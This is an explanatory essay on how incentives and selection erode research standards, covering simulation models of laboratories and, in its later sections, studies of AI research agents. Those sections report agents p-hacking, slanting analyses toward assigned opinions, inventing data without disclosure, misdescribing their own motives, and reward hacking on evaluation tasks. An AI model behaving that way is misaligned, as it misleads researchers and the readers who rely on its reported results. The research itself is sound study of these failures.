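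Wanting to be right is a motive separate from career rewards. Fanelli points out that scientists, like everyone else, tend to favour evidence for what they already believe, and that negative results disappoint them. A retired professor who spent 30 years defending a theory has no promotion to win, but she may still look harder for mistakes in an experiment when the result contradicts her theory. Fanelli also notes that career rewards can strengthen this tendency, because journals prefer the same positive results that please researchers.

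The football study suggests that answers can vary even without this motive. Silberzahn and colleagues asked the analysts what they expected to find, and these expectations didn't readily explain why their results differed. But the analysts were working on someone else's question, and people testing their own theories probably care more about the answer.

A many-analysts study could measure these motives separately. The organisers could give every team the same data but promise a randomly chosen half a bonus for a significant result. Because of the random assignment, any difference between the halves would be due to the reward and not to training or past selection. Some teams could also work on a theory they had publicly supported while others worked on a rival's, which would show whether they favour their own ideas even without a bonus.

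## How selecting for output lowers standards without anyone intending it

Weak methods can spread through a field even if every researcher is honest and nobody adopts them to get ahead. Suppose some laboratories happen to run smaller, quicker studies than others and so publish more papers. If universities hire whoever publishes most, these laboratories will place more of their students in permanent posts, and the students will keep using the methods they learned. After enough rounds of hiring, small, quick studies will be normal.

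Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, call this natural selection because it meets Darwin's three conditions. Methods differ between laboratories, the differences affect who gets a job, and young researchers learn their methods from successful older ones. Competition for jobs is severe. Smaldino and McElreath cite figures showing that junior evolutionary biologists hired by the CNRS, France's national research organisation, averaged 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

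### A model in which nobody cheats

To check that the argument works, Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 laboratories, none of which ever cheats. Each laboratory has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, which represents how rigorously it designs and analyses its studies. Rigour takes time, so at each time step a laboratory starts a new study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

One in ten of the hypotheses they test is true. A laboratory's power, W, covers the whole research process, including choices made after seeing the data, so it can be high even when samples are small. The false-positive rate is

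α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

A laboratory that declared every hypothesis true would have a power of 1, and the formula then gives a false-positive rate of 1. With a power of 0.8, the false-positive rate is 0.8/16, or 5%, at an effort of 75, and 0.8/1.2, or 67%, at an effort of 1.

Journals in the model publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. The table shows the effect on laboratories with a power of 0.8.

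| Effort | Studies per 100 time steps | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 time steps | Papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It runs 1.6 times as many studies, but most of the gap arises because each study is more than five times as likely to give a positive result, and the journals can't tell which positive results are false. The careless laboratory even makes more true discoveries, about 8 per 100 steps compared with 5, but it also publishes 60 false ones.

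At the end of each time step, the program replaces one laboratory. It retires the oldest of ten chosen at random, then copies the one with the highest total payoff from another random ten. At first, the payoff is the number of papers. Laboratories never change their own effort, and a copy usually has the same effort as its parent, but one time in a hundred it differs by a small random amount, typically about one unit.

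Smaldino and McElreath started every laboratory at an effort of 75 and a power of 0.8. When they let power vary and kept effort fixed, power and the false-positive rate both rose to 100%, so every study "confirmed" its hypothesis. They consider this case unrealistic because real laboratories would never get away with it. When they instead kept power at 0.8 and let effort vary, effort fell to very low levels and most published findings were false.

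A laboratory with an effort of 74 publishes only about 0.6% more than one with an effort of 75, a difference no hiring committee would notice. The advantage grows as effort falls, and lowering it from 2 to 1 yields 22% more papers.

In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) later dropped the assumption that careful work takes longer. False-positive rates in their model still rose when funders gave out grants at random or by publication record, so the decline in standards doesn't depend on careless work being quicker.

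### Why replication slows the decline without stopping it

In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, laboratories put less and less effort into their research even when other laboratories checked their findings. Journals published all replications, each worth half as much as a new finding, and a laboratory lost 100 times the value of a new finding if its result failed to replicate. Effort fell more slowly when half of all studies were replications, but it eventually reached the minimum.

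In a simpler version of the model without copying, careful laboratories (effort 75) did better on average than careless ones (effort 15) when there was enough replication. But the highest scorers were still careless laboratories that nobody had caught, and the full model copies high scorers.

For example, suppose careful laboratories publish 8 papers in a lifetime and careless ones 20, as in the table, with each paper earning one point. Suppose also that replications expose 40% of the careless laboratories, which lose 100 points each. Careless laboratories then average 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 80, or −20 points, while careful ones average 8. But if only the highest scorer in a group of five careful and five careless laboratories is copied, it will be a careful one only when all five careless ones have been exposed, which happens 0.4⁵, or 1%, of the time. Replication would have to expose about 87%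 of careless laboratories before a careful one was copied half the time.

*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kohrt's team rewrote the simulation from its published description, without help from the original authors until a later stage. The team reproduced the main results but found a coding error that had kept every laboratory at the starting replication rate of 1%, even when that rate was supposed to evolve. With the error fixed, replications rose to nearly 100% of all studies before falling again. In *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'*, Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged the error and said their conclusions still stood.

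The way the model awards points explains the corrected result. A careful laboratory's new study has only a 12.5% chance of a publishable result, worth one point, while a replication always earns half a point, so laboratories switch to replication. But journals accept replications whatever the outcome, so a careless replication earns as much as a careful one and takes less time. Replication can therefore become common in this model without being done well. Effort keeps falling until more than half of new studies come out positive, at an effort of about 3.6 if we ignore the penalties, and new research then earns more on average than replication again.

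### Stewart and Plotkin's reply

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, effort only makes testing more careful. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, added another benefit. A laboratory that reads widely and works out a theory can choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. They set the probability that a chosen hypothesis is true at

P(true) = (b₀ + b₁(e − 1)) / e

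A laboratory that makes the minimum effort gets b₀, and one that makes a very large effort gets close to b₁. In the main simulation, b₀ was 1% and b₁ was 25%.

Effort now rose, and false positives stayed near the lowest rate that the field's methods allowed. But when every laboratory got hypotheses with a 25% chance of being true regardless of effort, standards collapsed as before, because more effort no longer produced better hypotheses. In this model, a strong theory protects standards only if laboratories have to work to use it.

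The table shows how this happens. It uses Stewart and Plotkin's formulas with a minimum false-positive rate of 4%, takes the cost of effort from the earlier model, and assumes that careful tests still detect every true effect.

| Effort | Chosen hypotheses that are true | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 time steps | Papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 4% | 20 | 12% |
| 7 | 22% | 5% | 21 | 14% |
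| 2 | 13% | 8% | 19 | 34% |
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 100 | 99% |

A laboratory at an effort of 7 that cuts its effort slightly publishes less, because more of its hypotheses are false and its tests are still good enough to reject most of them. Raising effort slightly doesn't help it publish more either. But a laboratory that gave up all effort would publish almost five times as much. Good standards are therefore safe from gradual decline here, but not from a newcomer that reports everything as true, as a paper mill does. Stewart and Plotkin's simulations changed effort only in small steps, so they did not test a sudden drop to zero.

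The two models differ mainly because effort in Stewart and Plotkin's covers both choosing hypotheses and testing them, so a laboratory in their model can't choose carefully and test carelessly. If it could, selection would again favour careless testing, since in their formulas a less careful test never gives fewer positive results. The assumption seems too generous, because a psychologist can spend months on a theory and then try four analyses of the data, though some real laboratories may be careful or careless about everything.

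Stewart and Plotkin sum up their results in four rules. Fields should develop theory that lets researchers tell likely hypotheses from unlikely ones. They shouldn't rely on replication alone, because it helped when combined with theory but did not maintain standards without it. Different fields need different remedies, because better methods can partly make up for weaker theory. Bad science is always a danger, because a state where laboratories make no effort and publish everything is probably stable in every field.

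Replication worked best in their model as a fixed policy. When laboratories could choose how much to replicate, replication fell to low rates, and in some cases a high rate of replication moved a field with good standards back towards bad ones.

### Picking the best of many by a noisy score

Both models select laboratories and also copy them. Selection can mislead without any copying, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional case, where a high scorer's expected merit was only half the score. For bell curves of any width, the formula is:

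expected value = score × (variance of value) / (variance of value + variance of noise)

The size of the disappointment also depends on how many candidates the committee chooses from. In the table, value and noise each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

| Number of candidates | Average top score | Expected value of the top scorer | Average value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
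| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

With 100 candidates, the winner scores about 3.5 but is worth only about 1.8. A larger pool gives the committee a better winner, but also a larger gap between the winner's score and worth. Nobody in this example has a motive to mislead. An engineer choosing among 100 untested alloys with an imprecise gauge would see the same effect.

*Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability* covers 100 genetics papers that scanned the genome for places where differences in people's DNA are associated with a trait. The papers reported 1,652 such places, along with results from retesting them in new samples. If the published effects had been accurate, 90.7% should have replicated, but only 48% did. Correcting for the inflation caused by picking the strongest effects lowered the prediction to 53.8%. Selection by a noisy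 score therefore explained more than four-fifths of the shortfall.

Picking winners in this way can lower standards when students copy whatever raised the winner's score. The selection alone doesn't lower them, because the winner is still well above average. If the noise in the score is luck, students inherit only the value, because luck can't be passed on. But if that half of the score comes from lax methods, which students can learn, the best of 100 laboratories has about 1.8 units of value and 1.8 of laxity, and its students may pick up both. The committee sees the same score of 3.5 in either case.

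In Smaldino and McElreath's model with fixed power, almost the only way a laboratory can raise its score is to be less rigorous, so selection mainly favors lax laboratories. Laboratories have a better way to score highly in Stewart and Plotkin's model.

### What the models leave out

Time in these models is hard to relate to real careers. A simulated laboratory lasts about 100 time steps, and the simulations ran for a million steps, or about 10,000 lifetimes. At 30 years per lifetime, that would be 300,000 years. The decline is slow partly because new laboratories seldom differ from the ones they copy, and then only slightly. Real students differ more from their supervisors, and researchers can copy a successful rival mid-career, which Smaldino and McElreath expect would speed the decline. The model therefore suggests which way standards will drift but doesn't predict a noticeable change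 within a few decades.

The model also omits reputation, except as the penalty for a failed replication. Smaldino and McElreath accept that committees seldom judge scientists by volume alone, and that respect for careful work could offset the pressure in some fields. But reputation can also make matters worse. If committees favour papers in famous journals, and their editors want surprising results, selection will favour surprising claims, which are more likely to be false.

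Fields differ in how many of their hypotheses are true. In *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, McElreath and Smaldino (2015) had already identified this share and the false-positive rate as the two most important influences on how reliable research is. If half of the hypotheses are true instead of a tenth, selection still favours carelessness, but less strongly. The least careful laboratory in the first table then publishes only 2.8 times as much as the most careful one, and 45% of its papers are false instead of 88%. When Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens repeated their own simulations with half of the hypotheses true, they found the same pattern with fewer false discoveries.

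Few real fields select as strongly as a model that copies only the best of every ten laboratories. Smaldino and colleagues also tried a gentler rule, under which any laboratory could be copied with a probability proportional to its number of papers, and the results were only slightly less dramatic. That version didn't penalize failed replications, so it doesn't show whether replication would work better under gentler selection.

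The models also treat journals as fixed, although reviewers may learn from what they see published. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) adds reviewers who adapt and examines when their choices reinforce authors' behaviour.

### Which predictions have been tested

Smaldino and McElreath's own evidence concerns statistical power. In 1962 the psychologist Jacob Cohen warned that most psychology studies were too small, and many others repeated the warning. If scientists simply hadn't understood the problem, power should have risen after these warnings. Smaldino and McElreath combined 44 reviews of papers published between 1960 and 2011 in the social and behavioural sciences. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect (a fifth of a standard deviation), and power showed no sign of increasing over the period.

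That result fits the argument but is weak support for it, because the model predicts that standards will fall, whereas power only failed to rise. Large samples are expensive, which could keep studies small even if nobody counted papers. Researchers who deliberately maximised their output would also behave similarly. *Reproducibility of science* (Eisner, 2018) cites a model of such researchers, in which the best strategy is to run small studies with 10% to 40% power, half of which reach wrong conclusions. We therefore can't tell from low power alone whether researchers chose small studies to maximise their output or inherited the practice.

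Smaldino and McElreath also cite evidence that psychologists' common misunderstandings of statistics tend to produce more positive results, while mistakes that would hurt a career are much rarer. Ignorance alone should produce both kinds of mistake. Selection could explain the imbalance, but so could wishful thinking.

Newer data show that standards can improve. Schneck (2023), in *Are most published research findings false?*, analysed 35,515 psychology papers from 1975 to 2017. Average power to detect small effects was 23.3%, almost the same as Smaldino and McElreath's figure, but it began to rise after 2010 and reached 30.9% in 2017. Signs of publication bias and p-hacking hardly declined. *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices* found that the share of psychology articles reporting a power calculation rose from 10% in 2015–2016 to 30% in 2020–2021. But reporting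 a calculation doesn't guarantee a large enough sample.

In *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, Bogdan (2025) examined 240,355 psychology articles from 2004 to 2024. In every subfield, a smaller share of significant p-values now falls between 0.01 and 0.05, the range in which findings replicate least often. *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, Bogdan's summary for the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the median sample in social psychology grew from 80–100 people to about 250. Cheap online recruitment may account for some of this growth.

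Bogdan fairly presents these trends as evidence against the view that the pressures on scientists make decline inevitable. But they don't refute Smaldino and McElreath, who claimed only that standards would fall if the incentives stayed the same. The incentives seem to have changed. Leading journals used to publish weaker results than other journals, on average, but now publish stronger ones, and the citation advantage of stronger results has grown. Sample sizes also more than doubled in about ten years, which could hardly have happened through hiring alone, since many professors keep their posts for decades. Existing researchers must have changed how they worked, which neither model allows a laboratory to do.

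The models also predict that the most productive laboratories in a field with falling standards should have the least reliable findings. The studies by Fanelli and colleagues described earlier offer little support for this prediction. But productive authors may have more money and staff, which could hide the effect of careless methods on reliability. A fairer test would compare laboratories with similar resources and check whether their students kept the same methods and were more likely to get jobs.

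Bogdan's comparison of universities comes closer to what the models predict. Researchers at the highest-ranked universities, who have presumably done well in the competition for jobs, tend to publish the weakest p-values. But word usage in the articles suggests that about two-thirds of this link arises because these universities favour laborious, expensive topics with subtle effects. A psychologist who tests people's memory on two separate days will usually have a smaller sample than one who posts a personality questionnaire online, however careful they both are. Selection for weaker methods could explain at most the remaining third.

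## Whether AI research agents, which have no careers, fail in the same ways

An AI research agent is a language model that plans, carries out and writes up research steps using tools such as a statistics program. It can't win a job or a promotion, so its own career can't explain why it reports a false finding. But studying agents doesn't fully separate the effects of metrics from those of careers, because people with careers wrote the papers the agents learned from and give the agents instructions.

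An agent's failures can come from three sources. It may have picked up habits from human papers, most of which report significant results, and these habits should appear even with a neutral prompt. It may be obeying a user who wants a particular answer, in which case the failure should vary with the prompt. Or its developers may have trained it to get high scores, or built a program around it that keeps its highest-scoring outputs. The failure should then appear wherever the agent can score well without doing the task.

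These sources of gaming can combine. For example, a request for a "compelling" result leads an agent to search for significance only if it has learned that significant results are the compelling ones. Human ambition may still be behind two of the sources, because the agent may have learned its habits from a literature shaped by career pressure, or may be obeying an ambitious user. Training on scores is closest to the simulated laboratories of the previous section, in which nobody was ambitious.

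### What agents do with a neutral prompt

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. They ran each agent 20 times. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded in two runs, and Codex in three, that the data supported the hypothesis. Eight of 72 human teams had reached that conclusion.

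Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of the human teams, so it had many more chances to find support for the hypothesis. About a fifth of its estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts. A typical run therefore produced about ten supporting results that Claude Code could have selectively reported, but it seldom based its conclusion on them.

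The question may have made restraint easy, though, because the original study had found no clear effect and the agents could search the web for that answer or remember it from their training. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), some agents recalled the published result of the football study instead of analysing the data.

Agents can also repeat an existing analysis accurately. Given the original code for the immigration study, both agents reproduced its coefficients exactly, and the only mismatch came from a misprint in the published table. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* that the same two agents reproduced a large share of published findings across the social sciences.

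When agents have to design the analysis themselves, their answers vary. Bertran and colleagues ran nearly 5,000 sessions in which four language models tested three hypotheses. Although the researchers told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate, the estimates for a question about television news and political views ranged from negative to positive across prompts. In the immigration study, Codex's analyses varied less than those of human teams, as did those of the AI models in the finance project described earlier. Two statistical models from Codex typically shared 70% of the choices made in either, compared with about 45% for two from human teams or two from Claude Code.

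Less variety can also be a disadvantage. Only 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's included Eastern Europe, compared with 25% of the human teams. If leaving the region out affects the answer, a hundred more runs of the same agent would mostly repeat that choice, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

### Mistakes that no reward explains

Some of the agents' failures have nothing to do with metrics. Bertran and colleagues had a language model audit every session. It rejected 23% of the sessions run with a neutral prompt, for faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes a case from cancer research in which GPT-5.4 noticed outliers in the data, fitted a straight line anyway, and reported an association that a rank-based test did not support. A few extreme points can tilt a fitted line even when the other points show no trend,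 but ranking the values limits each point's influence.

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues described a broader failure of judgement in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents unpublished research questions in machine learning. The agents completed all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

The direction of an agent's errors can help separate bad judgement from gaming. An agent that simply chooses poor methods should miss real effects as well as report false ones, whereas the errors of an agent that selects for significance should mostly be false positives. The distinction isn't perfect, because some poor methods produce extra false positives even without such selection. Still, a benchmark such as the one in *Fisher-R1*, which has 425 hypothesis-testing tasks on real scientific data, could count the two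 kinds of error separately.

### Giving an agent an opinion

In the immigration study, human researchers who favoured immigration tended to report that it increased support for welfare, and those who opposed it tended to report the reverse. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether agents would divide in the same way if their prompt contained a short paragraph stating an opinion. They used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. They told every agent to be rigorous, to fit 100 models over ten rounds, and to choose one to report.

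The gap between the two sides' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap among human researchers. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship, about 40% of the gap remained. The two sides hardly differed in the first round, but they moved apart as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next. The choice of a final model widened the gap further.

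Two agents assigned opposite opinions got nearly the same small negative estimates from a simple analysis. Their notes show that the anti-immigration agent took the estimates as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that the countries differed in other ways and decided to adjust for that. Either response would be reasonable from a researcher with no stake in the answer, but each agent looked for flaws only when the result went against its assigned view.

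The agent behaved like the retired professor who looks harder for mistakes in an experiment with unwelcome results, except that it had no theory to defend. It was probably imitating the way people on each side argue, so the failure would be partly obedience and partly learned habit. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight, so the problem isn't limited to immigration.

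Newer models don't seem to slant their results toward an assigned opinion. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) repeated the immigration experiment with the same prompts. With Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported significant negative effects and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant positive ones, much as before. With the newer Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned opinion. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that an anti-immigration opinion had no detectable effect on the estimates of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, though it changed how the agents built their statistical models.

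Because Gunsilius and colleagues kept the prompts fixed, the change must come from the models. Sonnet 5.5 presumably learned from much the same literature as Sonnet 4.6, so exposure to human papers doesn't make this failure inevitable. The failure's disappearance also shows that findings about agents can go out of date quickly.

### Asking for a supporting result

An explicit request has a larger effect than an opinion. In another version of their experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Codex found support in 5 runs, up from 3, which could easily be chance.

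Claude Code's estimates barely changed. The share that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%, within the margin of error. But it drew conclusions from the estimates differently. With the neutral prompt, it quoted a rule it had set in advance in half of its conclusions, such as requiring a significant negative effect on at least four of six outcomes. With the new prompt, it did so in only 2 of 20. In 12 runs, Claude Code set no rule, and at least ten of those found support.

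The agent was following its instructions, so this is not a sign that it wants significant results for itself. The result also shows that an agent can reach a distorted conclusion without running a distorted analysis, because when 53 models give mixed answers, it can decide afterwards which ones count.

Bertran and colleagues tried five prompts, from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that openly encouraged p-hacking. The share of sessions that supported the hypothesis differed between these two prompts by 34 percentage points for the question about television news and 66 points for a trial of AI coding tools. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference by comparison.

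Agents that looked for support also failed the audit more often, except for one model, whose rejection rate changed little under the strongest prompt.

| Model | Rejected with a neutral prompt | Rejected when asked to seek support | Rejected when encouraged to p-hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 41% | 48% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 82% | 84% |

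Some of the increase may have occurred because the auditor knew about the request, since it read the whole transcript, including the prompt. In any case, an audit gives little protection if a user can keep trying. If 84% of analyses are rejected, a user would need about six attempts on average to get one that passes, which would cost about $10 at the $1.68 per analysis that Miao and colleagues paid.

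Agents may be more likely to p-hack when the request sounds respectable. Asher and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which two coding agents analysed four datasets with null results. They compared neutral prompts, open pressure for significance, and prompts that presented a search through specifications as legitimate reporting. According to Miao and colleagues, two earlier studies of prompting show that users can "jailbreak" agents into inflating their estimates, while neutral prompts or a hint about the desired direction shift results only modestly. Jailbreaking means wording a request to get past a model's safeguards, so agents seem to have some resistance to p-hacking.

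A researcher can use an obedient agent to game metrics in familiar ways. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a researcher who rewords a prompt, changes the settings and reruns the model until a result is significant. This is ordinary p-hacking, and the agent's lack of a career makes no difference.

### Asking for a compelling finding

A user can get a false positive without favouring either side of a question. Gunsilius and colleagues invented a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The data included nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, at 6 and 12 months, and the programme affected none of them. The researchers asked the agent, on behalf of a team, for a "compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study", and encouraged the agent to explore the data, explain its choice and discuss how exploratory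 the finding was.

Four agents reported a significant result on 54% to 98% of such datasets. The last column of the table below gives the number of independent tests that would produce each rate, calculated from the earlier formula, 1 − 0.95^k. For comparison, the table includes the simulated psychologist with four open choices from *False-Positive Psychology*.

| Who chose the analysis | Significant results when no effect exists | Equivalent number of independent tests |
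|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 15 |
| Psychologist with four open choices | 61% | 18 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 41 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 76 |

Testing each of the 18 outcomes once would give at least one significant result no more than about 60% of the time. Luna must therefore have varied something else too, such as which participants to include or what to adjust for. Opus could have reached its 54% by testing every outcome once, with no other changes to the analysis.

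Each analysis was sound by itself. Gunsilius and colleagues took programs that Luna had written in a related test and ran them on thousands of new datasets that contained no effect. The programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, as valid tests should. The false positives came from choosing the analysis after seeing the results, which is the garden of forking paths again, though the agent had no career and no theory of its own.

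The team got the same result with real data from three published studies, after either shuffling who had received the treatment or adding an imaginary treatment. Luna reported significant effects on 97% of 102 such datasets. Agents can also find real effects. Luna analysed 99 datasets in which the invented programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, and in 87 of them it chose an outcome that the programme really affected.

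The wording of the request surely contributed, since a team that wants one compelling finding is unlikely to be pleased with none. But obedience can't be the whole explanation, because all four agents had the same task and their rates differed by 44 percentage points. Opus reported a nonsignificant result nearly half the time and still answered the request. The difference must come from how developers built and trained the models, but the experiment doesn't show whether human papers or training scores were responsible. It also didn't include a neutral prompt for comparison.

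The request mentioned a next study, so the team may treat the finding as a reason to collect new data, which would do little harm. But if the team copies the p-value into a paper, readers will think the false-positive rate is 5% when it is 98%.

### Replaying an agent to see whether the result mattered

Unlike a human researcher, an agent can easily be made to forget a dataset and analyse a slightly different one. Gunsilius and colleagues drew random subsamples of the data and ran the agent's chosen analysis on each. They sorted the subsamples by whether the p-value was at least as small as the one the agent had reported. Then they gave each subsample to a fresh copy of the agent and recorded whether it chose the same analysis.

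If the agent chose its analysis for reasons unrelated to the result, it should choose it equally often in both groups. Let a be the share of copies that choose it on favourable subsamples and b the share on unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value is then:

corrected p = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If Luna's copies choose an analysis equally often on favourable and unfavourable subsamples, the correction leaves its p-value unchanged. For the employment trial, they chose the original analysis on 10.1% of favourable subsamples and only 0.3% of unfavourable ones. At those average rates, a reported p-value of 0.01 becomes about 0.25. When each analysis was corrected, with an allowance for the limited number of copies, 5.1% of results remained significant, close to the rate a valid test should give.

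The method assumes that an agent behaves similarly with small and large datasets. It also fails when no copy repeats the original choice, which happened for 19 of 99 analyses. But it measures selection directly, without relying on what the agent says about its motives.

That proved useful in a test with the immigration data. The prompt came from an imaginary researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted to lead a policy brief with the most compelling finding. Luna tried six outcomes and found a negative estimate for each. It then reported the clearest result, that countries with more immigrants showed less support for government help for the unemployed. The researcher would probably have preferred the opposite. Prompts with a pro-immigration slant led to this same analysis in 13 of 20 runs, and prompts with an anti-immigration slant did so in 11 of 20.

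So Luna wasn't telling the user what they wanted to hear, but its choice still depended on significance. Its copies chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, which raises the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. Luna had described its search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", so it had apparently learned to write like a careful researcher without fully learning to act like one.

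Agents also tried to correct their p-values for the number of tests. This didn't solve the problem, because they chose which tests to count after looking at the data. For example, an agent that explores many subgroups, settles on one, and then adjusts only for the six outcomes it tested there leaves most of its search out of the correction.

Not every agent reports results selectively. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents data from a famous study of minimum wages in fast-food restaurants and asked for the most statistically compelling result. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 committed to the same analysis every time.

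### Programs that keep the best result

Some systems go further than coding agents and automate the whole process from idea to finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four kinds of misconduct or carelessness. The tests used a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, invented so that it could not have been in either system's training data.

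In one test, the systems had to choose benchmarks, the standard datasets on which researchers compare methods. They picked 4 of 20 datasets of varying difficulty, knowing only how well earlier methods had done on each. They tended to pick datasets with high earlier scores, which were the easier ones, or the first few on the list. But they avoided datasets on which their own methods did well, so they can't have been choosing benchmarks to make themselves look good.

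To check for cheating with test data, Luo and colleagues assigned wrong answers to some of the puzzles. If 20% of the test answers are wrong at random, a system that has learned the true rule can score only about 80%, and a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the test answers. Neither system had seen them, but both sometimes invented data or used only part of the data they had, and didn't mention it in the papers they wrote.

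Luo and colleagues also found no deliberate misuse of performance measures. But the systems' choices depended on the order in which the prompt listed the measures, and the systems sometimes replaced the measure the user had specified. This looks like carelessness, because a researcher gaming a result would choose the most flattering measure, not the first on the list.

The fourth test found a problem closer to p-hacking. Both systems run several experiments and use an internal score to decide which to report. That score depends partly on performance on the test data, so the systems favoured experiments that did well there even when their other results were weak. Suppose ten methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a system tests each on 1,000 examples. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 72% by luck, and the system will report that as the method's accuracy.

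Of the agent studies, this one separates the sources most clearly. No user asked for an inflated score, and the selection rule is enough to produce one even if the system learned nothing from human papers. Developers can easily change the rule by hiding the test results until the system has decided what to report.

A collection of machine-written papers could show whether anything similar happens in economics. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) links to an analysis of whether agents p-hacked in 651 policy evaluations they wrote without human guidance. Since no user steered individual papers, a cluster of p-values just below 0.05 would point to learned habits or to how the project selected its results, rather than to a user's desire for a particular finding.

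### What logs show that papers hide

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could detect the four problems. Given only the finished paper, the model judged correctly 51% of the time, about as well as guessing if half the papers are faulty. Its accuracy rose to 74% when it also had the system's code and its logs, which contain the losing experiments as well as the winning one reported in the paper.

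Human reviewers have the same difficulty. Miao and colleagues showed people with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields summaries of 40 analyses by their opinionated agents, with about as much detail as a published paper. A majority of reviewers found no major error in 31 of them. An AI reviewer passed 137 of all 160 analyses, and it passed the two sides of each question at similar rates. Most of the analyses were defensible, and the bias lay in which defensible analysis the agent chose, so reviewers could miss it without being careless.

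Logs therefore give agents one advantage over people, because an agent's discarded analyses can remain on file, while a psychologist who drops a questionnaire after a null result may leave no record. But a log also contains the agent's stated reasons, which can contradict what it did, as when Luna denied that the results had affected its choice. An auditor should give more weight to the list of analyses than to the explanation. Even at 74% accuracy, Luo and colleagues' detector made about one mistake in four.

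### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means that an AI system gets a high reward or test score without doing the intended task. Developers often train a model by having it attempt many tasks, scoring the attempts automatically, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If some attempts pass the test through a shortcut, training reinforces the shortcut along with the legitimate solutions.

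Suppose a model's honest attempts pass 20% of the time and a shortcut always passes, but the model uses the shortcut in only 1% of attempts. If each round of training makes the model reproduce the mix of attempts that passed, it will use the shortcut in more than half of its attempts after three rounds.

| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 20% |
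| 3 | 56% |
| 4 | 86% |

Real training changes a model more gradually. It also improves honest attempts, which reduces the shortcut's advantage. Developers also look for shortcuts and penalise them. The example still has the conditions that Smaldino and McElreath described for laboratories: attempts differ, the score determines which ones are kept, and the next version inherits what worked. The decline is much faster than in their simulation because the shortcut passes five times as often as honest work, whereas a slightly less careful laboratory publishes only slightly more.

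In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. The upper figure is very rough, because METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, but even a much smaller range would make the score hard to use.

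The model probably didn't cheat out of obedience, since someone measuring its ability has no reason to want it to cheat. Training on scores is a plausible cause, but the time horizon alone doesn't prove it, because the model could also have learned to cheat from human writing, which contains plenty of advice on passing tests without doing the work.

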